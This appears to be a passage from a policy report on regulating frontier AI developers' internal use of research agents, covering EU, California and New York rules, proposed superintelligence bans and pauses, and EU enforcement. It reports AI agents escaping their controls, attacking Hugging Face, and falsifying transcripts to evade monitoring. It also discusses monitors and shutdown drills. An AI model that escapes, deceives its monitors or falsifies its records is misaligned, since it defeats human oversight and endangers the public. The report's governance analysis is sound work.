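The Code's main weakness is that the Model Report and the first full risk assessment are not due until the model goes on the market. Until then, a signatory can rely on lighter tests that it schedules itself and that need not meet the Code's standards of rigour. A model could therefore spend months doing AI research before anyone assessed it fully. Signatories also decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, and the Code sets no minimum for human review and no level of automation at which research must stop.

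In practice, much depends on the thresholds companies set in their own safety policies, which they are free to revise. Pistillo compares the 2025 versions.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracks whether a system can accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability |
| Anthropic | One threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Another is a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, roughly the growth of computing power adjusted for better methods |
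| Google DeepMind | One threshold is AI progress becoming substantially faster than its historical rate. Another is the ability to replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

In late 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that models with better supporting software might not be far from doing so. In October 2026, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. That would arguably count as "substantially" faster under Google's wording, but under Anthropic's, Anthropic itself would have to decide whether it was "dramatic". A public threshold based on the computing power spent on research agents would avoid that problem, with the companies' own tests as an additional trigger.

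### Seven duties

A binding rule needs to specify when each duty begins, what the developer must do and how an outsider could tell that it did so.

| Duty | Trigger | Required act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | First use outside sealed testing; any large increase in copies, tools or permissions | Assess loss of control fully for that particular use | Dated assessment, test results, randomly chosen transcripts |
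| Limits on access | An agent works with the company's code or computing clusters | Grant only what the task needs, with no open internet by default | Access settings and a record of every exception |
| Logging and approval | An agent proposes to change training code, training data, security or monitoring, or to start a large run | Log the request where no agent can edit it; have a named person decide | Logs, decisions and the time each reviewer took |
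| Security of weights | Training starts on a model that the developer expects to be covered | Register and encrypt every copy; restrict who and what can reach it | The register and an outside security review |
| Shutdown | Before internal use, then every three months | Stop every copy within a fixed time in an unannounced drill | Timed records of the drill, including failures |
| Incident reporting | Staff have reason to believe that a model escaped, attacked a system or got around its controls | Tell the regulator within 24 or 72 hours, then investigate | The report and preserved logs |
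| Protection for staff | Anyone working on the models reports a danger or a breach | Do not retaliate; keep a confidential route to the regulator open | Contracts, notices to staff, records of complaints |

For risk assessment, the Code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as enough for most evaluations. That is about twice the 14 days that Anthropic has decided to wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The Code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show a regulator what the test looked like, but they would include a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for evaluations of loss-of-control risk.

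**Limits on access** are the easiest duty to check. Stix and colleagues recommend asking first whether the task needs a tool, and then what else an agent could do with it. An agent that needs public software could use an internal copy of approved packages, which might have prevented the RubyGems incident. Stix and colleagues also expect that future systems could manipulate poorly informed staff into granting wider permissions. Someone who does not work with the agent should therefore decide whether to expand its access.

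**Human approval** works only if reviewers have time to think. If 1,000 agents each made one request an hour and a careful review took five minutes, about 83 people would have to be reviewing at all times. The duty to obtain approval must therefore apply only to a short list of consequential actions. Even then, reviewers may start approving everything, so the company should occasionally insert requests that should be rejected and record how many reviewers approve.

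The Code is most specific about the **security of weights**. It requires companies to keep a register of every stored copy and to check at least every six months who has access. It also treats a model as a possible insider threat, so it requires sandboxes and checks of training data for tampering. Its requirements for outside attackers are less demanding. Every signatory must plan for about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but each company decides whether to expect attacks by a government. For a model that could automate AI research, a law should name states among the attackers a company must plan for.

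Current rules largely omit shutdown. The Code defines loss of control partly as the inability to shut a model down, yet its examples of safety measures do not include a tested way to do this. A drill would show whether staff can find all the copies of a model, cut off their access and keep essential services running without them. It would be less informative about a model that resisted or had already copied itself elsewhere, so regulators should treat a good result as evidence about the company's preparation, not about the model.

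**Incident reporting** deadlines under the Code depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

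These deadlines suit harm that has already happened better than a model that is still active outside its controls. A rule on loss of control could require a report within 24 hours if the model is still active, and within 72 hours if staff have contained it. Under the Code, the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. Starting the clock when staff have reasonable grounds for suspicion would remove that advantage. The first report could then be short and partly wrong, as long as the company corrected it.

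**Protection for staff** matters because employees may be the only people outside management who know about an unreleased model. The Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the drafting considered existing legal protections too limited and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that allows anonymous reports. The Office opened one in November 2025. Such a channel helps little if the law is unclear about whether it covers internal deployment, because employees then cannot be sure there is a breach to report.

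### California and New York

The American state laws go further than the EU's by expressly covering internal use. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended.

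| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than $10^{26}$ operations of training compute | The same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Risks from internal use | A summary of assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule |
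| Reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for staff | Only for certain safety staff | None in the Act |

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They do not set a standard the framework must meet, so a company could comply by adopting weak limits and following them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

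Checking compliance is harder still. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's narrow whistleblower protection is therefore a serious flaw. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer outside this group who saw an agent tampering with training code might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

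SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the staff it covers. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protection and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts.

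Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called this a mistake. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents did falsify their transcripts, but to qualify, the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

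New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two states now define an incident the same way. The original 2025 bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or the escape of its weights, if the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. That definition was better for addressing loss of control, and dropping it probably weakened the law more than the shorter deadline strengthened it.

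OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026). An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, already contained stronger provisions. Those that SB 53 left out include a shutdown capability, safety procedures before training, annual audits and 72-hour reporting (ZwillGen, 2025).

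Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that what California does next may matter well beyond the state. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The state must also start publishing annual figures on the incidents it reviews. Because the definition is so narrow, a low figure would be weak evidence that laboratories are safe.

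### Detailed rules or general duties

Specific rules become outdated quickly, as Schuett and colleagues warned. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If frontier time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold between reviews. A rule written for agents that work for an hour might make little sense for agents that work for days.

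General duties last longer than specific rules. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo, so following common practice was no defence. A general duty of care could similarly require an AI company to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard before its competitors do. The drawback is that a company may learn what the duty requires only after a loss, as the tugboat's owner did, and a loss of control over AI may be irreversible.

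New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that the original RAISE bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the details can change without a new statute. But separate rules in fifty states would be hard on developers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) already describes the law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal framework.

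The best compromise may be to treat internal deployment the way the Code already treats security. The Code lists specific measures but lets a signatory replace most of them with others that achieve the same objective, provided it justifies the change. A new company would have a clear list to follow, and an experienced one could improve on it. Deadlines, the ban on agents editing their own logs, and protection for staff should stay fixed, because better technology is no reason to relax them.

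Detailed documentation also takes work. Kierans and colleagues argue that aviation's strict requirements for documenting software have not stifled innovation, and have helped companies by making liability more predictable. But aviation software changes far more slowly than a frontier company's code, so the comparison is a better argument for keeping good records than for copying aviation's procedures. Agents could produce most of the records needed, as long as people checked samples.

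### When models become harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which affects some of the seven duties more than others. Reviewers who misunderstand what an agent is doing can make poor decisions, and a company cannot report an incident it does not notice. Restricting access and protecting model weights depend much less on reading a model's reasoning. As monitoring weakens, a regulator should rely more on limiting what an agent can access.

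The Code provides a starting point. Signatories must tell the AI Office about changes that affect its view of systemic risk, for example if a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read. They must also describe the limits of their safeguards, including cases where training against bad behaviour makes it harder to detect later. But the Code attaches no automatic consequence to either disclosure.

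A binding rule could tie an agent's permissions to the results of monitoring tests. If monitors caught at least 99% of staged misbehaviour, the agent might be allowed to change ordinary code with occasional human checks. Between 95% and 99%, a person would have to approve every change. Below 95%, the agent would return to a sealed environment. These figures are illustrative. The regulator would need to choose some of the tests and keep them secret from the developer.

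Under this rule, a company that could not monitor its newest model could still use an older one or give the new one narrower work. It would lose some speed, but it would also have a commercial reason to build models that people can monitor. Developers could fairly object to a rule that required perfect monitoring of every model, because nobody knows how to do that, but this rule would not require it.

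## Bans and limits on the pace of development

Rules that tie an agent's permissions to monitoring results slow a company down only as a side effect. Some legislators and campaigners want the law to slow or stop frontier development on purpose, because they think safeguards are falling behind the models. Their proposals combine four kinds of rule.

A ban on a result forbids anyone to create a certain kind of system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers may use any method and any amount of computing power as long as they do not create such a system. Regulators would enforce the ban by testing models, so they would often discover a breach only after the forbidden system existed.

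Bans on a development method usually target recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI without people controlling the process. Under such a ban, a company could keep making stronger models as long as its staff stayed in charge of the research. Inspectors would check what the company's AI agents do rather than how capable they are.

An input cap limits something developers need, most often training compute. Developers can plan for such a cap, as they can for a compute trigger, but both are only loosely related to danger.

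A pause stops some class of work for a time, and its effect depends largely on the conditions for starting and ending it. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A later statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence with no set end date, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. A draft bill on data centres quotes both texts (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

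### The main drafts

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses every kind of rule except a compute cap. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which predates the bill's introduction, defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

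The bill would outlaw not only superintelligence but also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

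The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. A British bill would also ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

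The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, relies much more on compute. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. It would also forbid using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare smaller runs down to $10^{22}$ FLOP and accept monitoring. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 56 hours.

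As with the AI Act's threshold, better training methods would gradually weaken this cap. Suppose a capability takes $C_0$ operations today and developers halve the compute it needs every $T$ years. They can reach it under a cap $K$ after

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{C_0}{K}$$

A capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today would fit under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 6.6 years if the compute required halves every year, and in 3.3 years if it halves every six months. The treaty therefore also forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its most intrusive provision, because much of the work that reduces the compute needed for training is ordinary computer science, and universities do a good deal of it.

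*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose capabilities the developer cannot reliably predict. It would also limit how generally capable any system may become. The plan is strict enough to forbid models that several companies already have, as the breakouts of 2026 show.

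*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would not halt any development at the outset. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This is the easiest of the international drafts to accept but also the easiest to weaken, because institutes would have to be willing to order a pause against their own country's leading company.

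The newest proposal is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the percentage of its compute that a very large developer could use for frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running research agents. The second would bar the developer from using a new model to automate frontier research for a set period after the model's weights last changed, though it could still train, evaluate or sell the model, or use it for safety and security. The rules would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues favour the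 bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

A cap on the percentage of compute used for research slows research once and then lets it grow as before. If a company devotes 60% of its compute to research and the law allows 30%, its research compute halves. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute is back at the old level a year later. The company could also raise its allowance by serving more customers. This may be why SB 27 goes further. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill also sets minimum spending on safety and security, and could lead to direct limits on how fast capabilities advance, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, although he says he would not have a year earlier. SB 11, introduced in California at the same time, would impose an outright moratorium.

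### Whether a developer could know it was in breach

A fair prohibition lets people work out in advance what it forbids. The drafts differ a lot in how well they do this and in whether they would outlaw models that millions of people already use.

| What the rule forbids | Can a developer tell before training? | Effect on present models |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | No; it depends on tests of the finished model and on which people it competes with | Arguably covers the best of them |
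| AI with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Usually, because the previous model already has it | Almost certainly covers frontier models |
| AI that can break out of its environment | Only by inference from earlier models | Covers models that have already done so |
| Agents that change a frontier model's training without human approval | Yes; the company decides what its agents may do | Restricts how companies use them |
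| Training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Yes | Leaves existing models alone but prevents most successors |

"Match or exceed" is hard to apply because models are much better at coding than at work that requires judgment. A regulator would have to decide which tasks count, how many make a "broad range", and whether to compare the model with an average person or a specialist. Press accounts of the bill as introduced use only "exceeds", which would make the definition somewhat narrower but no easier to test. The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to test, because nobody can try it in an experiment.

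Reason makes a more damaging criticism of the precursor traits. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by the sponsors' own description, current frontier models already have a forbidden trait. The text also covers models that "greatly accelerate" research, and METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Today's models may therefore qualify even if "automate" means automating all of AI research, which their judgment is still too weak to do. The traits Roll Call describes are broader still. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone, and an agent that edits its own stored instructions is arguably modifying its own functions.

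The criticism therefore looks right. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he may well intend that, but a company could breach it merely by keeping a copy of a capable model. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, and a developer that trained a successor to a model with a listed trait could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. If Congress wants to stop frontier development altogether, a compute cap would do so more openly, and companies would know what was prohibited.

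A ban on a method works better because it forbids conduct that the company chooses. The difficulty is defining "control". Engineers already rely on AI to write code, and nobody proposes to ban that. At the other extreme, agents could design a training run, start it and hand their work to the model it produces while their supervisors read a weekly summary. A workable ban would cover cases where agents change the training of a frontier model and nobody with the power to refuse the change has understood it.

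The conditions for ending a pause have a similar problem. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end its pause once a department exists and has written rules, neither of which shows that anyone can control the models. A president could prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it quickly with weak rules. The data-centre bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would end its moratorium on construction only when new legislation "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That condition is clear, but it depends on a vote rather than on safety. Scientific consensus is a better reason to resume than either, although someone would have to decide when scientists agreed.

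A pause would be easier to justify if test results determined when it started and ended. The monitoring tests that set agents' permissions could also be used for this. Training of more capable models could stop when monitors catch less than 95% of staged misbehaviour and resume once they catch 99%. The gap between the two figures would keep small changes in the results from repeatedly starting and ending the pause.

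### A tenth prohibition in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act contains its nine bans. They cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. If legislators simply added superintelligence to the list, the ban would apply after a company had built the system, and Article 2(8) would still exclude the research that led to it. A useful prohibition would have to name training and internal use, cover models as well as systems, and state that the research exclusions do not apply. It might read:

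> No person may allow an AI system to design, train or modify a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk unless a named individual has understood and approved each significant change before it takes effect. This prohibition applies to research, testing and internal use.

An annex would define "significant", probably with the same list of actions as the duty on logging and approval. Engineers could still use coding assistants, and agents could still propose experiments. The clause would also apply to a company that failed to notice what its agents were doing, because "allow" does not require intent. Its weakness is that "understood" is hard to prove. A company with thousands of agents could satisfy the wording while its staff followed very little of the work. A limit on the compute spent on research agents, like the one proposed in SB 27, would make that failure less dangerous.

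A ban on a result is harder to add to Article 5, though a narrow one is possible. It could list abilities that evaluators can test, such as disabling a shutdown mechanism or copying weights to an outside computer without detection. The offence should be to continue training the model, or to use it outside sealed evaluation, after finding such an ability or failing to run the required test. The developer would then know that it was about to break the law, and could stop. Penalising the discovery itself would give developers a strong reason not to run the test.

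The same approach answers much of Reason's objection. Companies would have to contain or retrain an existing model that failed the tests, but they would not be criminals for having made it.

### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

While legislators debated compulsory limits, Anthropic tried a voluntary one. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, explains that Amodei meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outside evaluators confirm the result, rather than stopping. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

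He also asked the US government to mediate between competitors or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver, because companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. In July, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a way to pace development. A statutory limit avoids the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

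In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

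The essay proposes five elements for federal legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a mechanism for pacing the frontier. Amodei wants these to be a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with that but considers Anthropic's own standards "still woefully inadequate". He points out that a company that races towards superintelligence to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race.

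The six-week delay seems to have gained very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is to be expected because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors continued all their work.

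A unilateral pause can delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by at most the pausing side's lead over its nearest rival, however long the pause lasts. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, shutting down Anthropic entirely could delay that capability by a few months at most. A rule that paused every US company could delay it by up to 6 to 12 months, or longer if Chinese developers depend on American chips and models for their progress.

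This assumes that rivals don't react. They might speed up to take the leader's customers, or slow down because they feel less pressure. Several company heads have hinted at the second. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such statements commit them to little while nobody else is stopping, but they suggest that a limit on everyone would meet less resistance than a limit on one company.

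The 14-day wait has a small effect for a different reason. Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so they lose a little over one day of progress if the new model makes research 10% faster, and nearly five days if it makes research 50% faster. The wait therefore matters more as AI does more of the research, which makes it a sensible safeguard against self-improvement even though it barely slows the company now. Its main value is probably that it gives staff two weeks to test the model before they use it to develop its successor.

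The estimate is thus a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but not against binding limits. It also gives reason to expect little from short pauses. Even if every developer had delayed pretraining by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would have arrived at most about six weeks later. The delay would be useful only if companies used it to fix something specific, as Anthropic says it is doing with the security of its weights.

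### The case for resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their priorities are institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

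Resilience has an advantage over every rule in the drafts because it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence, find a secret data centre or guess which model will misbehave. A hospital that can work without its network is safer whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped agent. If capabilities translate slowly into effects, society has more time to prepare than the charts suggest, and a ban could sacrifice large benefits in medicine and science to prevent a danger that was not imminent.

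The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside frontier companies, which can give a new model access to their code without first persuading cautious customers or retraining an old workforce. No institution had to adopt the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face breach before they could act. Resilience also helps much more with a Bounded loss of control than with a Strict one, because it helps people recover from damage such as a failed power grid, and recovery from extinction is impossible. Building resilience takes years, so its supporters also have some reason to want slower frontier development, if only to allow time to finish that work.

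In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent and unilateral. But he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

### Pushing work to less careful developers

The most common objection to a pause is that if careful companies or countries stop unilaterally, those that care less about safety will continue the work and build the first dangerous system. President Trump put it more bluntly at the United Nations in September, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledges that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement.

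The objection is strongest against a pause by a single company, because a less careful rival may be only weeks behind. It is weaker against a rule that covers all the leading companies in a country, and weaker still if that country also controls the supply of chips. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and export controls for that purpose. Whether such measures could hold for years depends on international enforcement.

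The objection also depends on today's leaders being the careful ones. Yet the breakouts of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised in their published policies to halt or pause development if safeguards proved inadequate. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none had done anything meaningful to honour that promise by September 2026. Less careful developers might well do worse, but they would have to be much worse to justify racing them, because racing also leaves the leaders less time for safety.

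A pause that stops training but not the construction of data centres can create a new danger. A developer whose compute doubles every year could resume after two years with a run four times the size of the one it abandoned, and the jump in capability might be larger than any its staff had handled. Legislators could prevent this by lifting the limit in steps, for instance by allowing each new run to use at most twice the compute of the last one that passed its safety tests.

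## Inspection and verification

A rule that lets a company double its compute after each successful safety test works only if outsiders can check both the compute and the test. In the EU, the AI Office alone is responsible for these checks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). No national authority can step in if the Office misses something.

### From an alert to a recall

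Four articles of the Act set out how the Commission can get from a suspicion about a model to its removal from the market.

| Article | Power | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and information | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
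| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Consultation of the AI Board, where the member states sit; then either insufficient answers under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | The Commission requests mitigation | An evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 93 | The Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | Only that the step is "necessary and appropriate" |

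The Commission can act without an alert from the scientific panel. If the panel sends one, it must give the facts and its reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. A simple majority of the panel's 60 experts must approve the alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A third of them can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse. Panel members must be independent of the companies, so they are much more likely to notice a danger in a released model than in an internal one. So are businesses that build on a model, which can complain to the Commission about its provider, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). To learn of dangers in unreleased models, the AI Office depends mainly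 on the company and its staff.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documents a provider wrote to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the provider's answers to its information requests were insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk itself, without first requesting documents. This second legal basis is better for loss of control because it is quicker.

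Once an evaluation begins, the Office has strong formal rights. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for at least as much access as the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

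According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 without any evaluation, but the page does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Read literally, this makes it easier for the Commission to correct a missing copyright policy than a missing safeguard against a model escaping. To require the safeguard, it would have to evaluate the model first, restrict the model's sale, or fine the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment binding. Such a commitment could probably cover safeguards inside the laboratory, which a recall would not affect.

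The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power would again not cover a model that its developer never intends to sell.

### The first four months of enforcement

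So far the Commission is known to have used only its power to demand information. It first did so in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

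The Commission's language became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Brussels had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breakouts. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also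 asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and the start of formal proceedings could be delayed until January. By 6 December, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no measure under Article 93.

The Commission's caution is partly justified, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the tests in which the breakouts began, and losing the first case in court would weaken every later one. But the Commission did not need to settle that dispute to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack and was already on the EU market. If the time horizons of frontier models kept doubling every four months, they doubled while the Commission was collecting documents.

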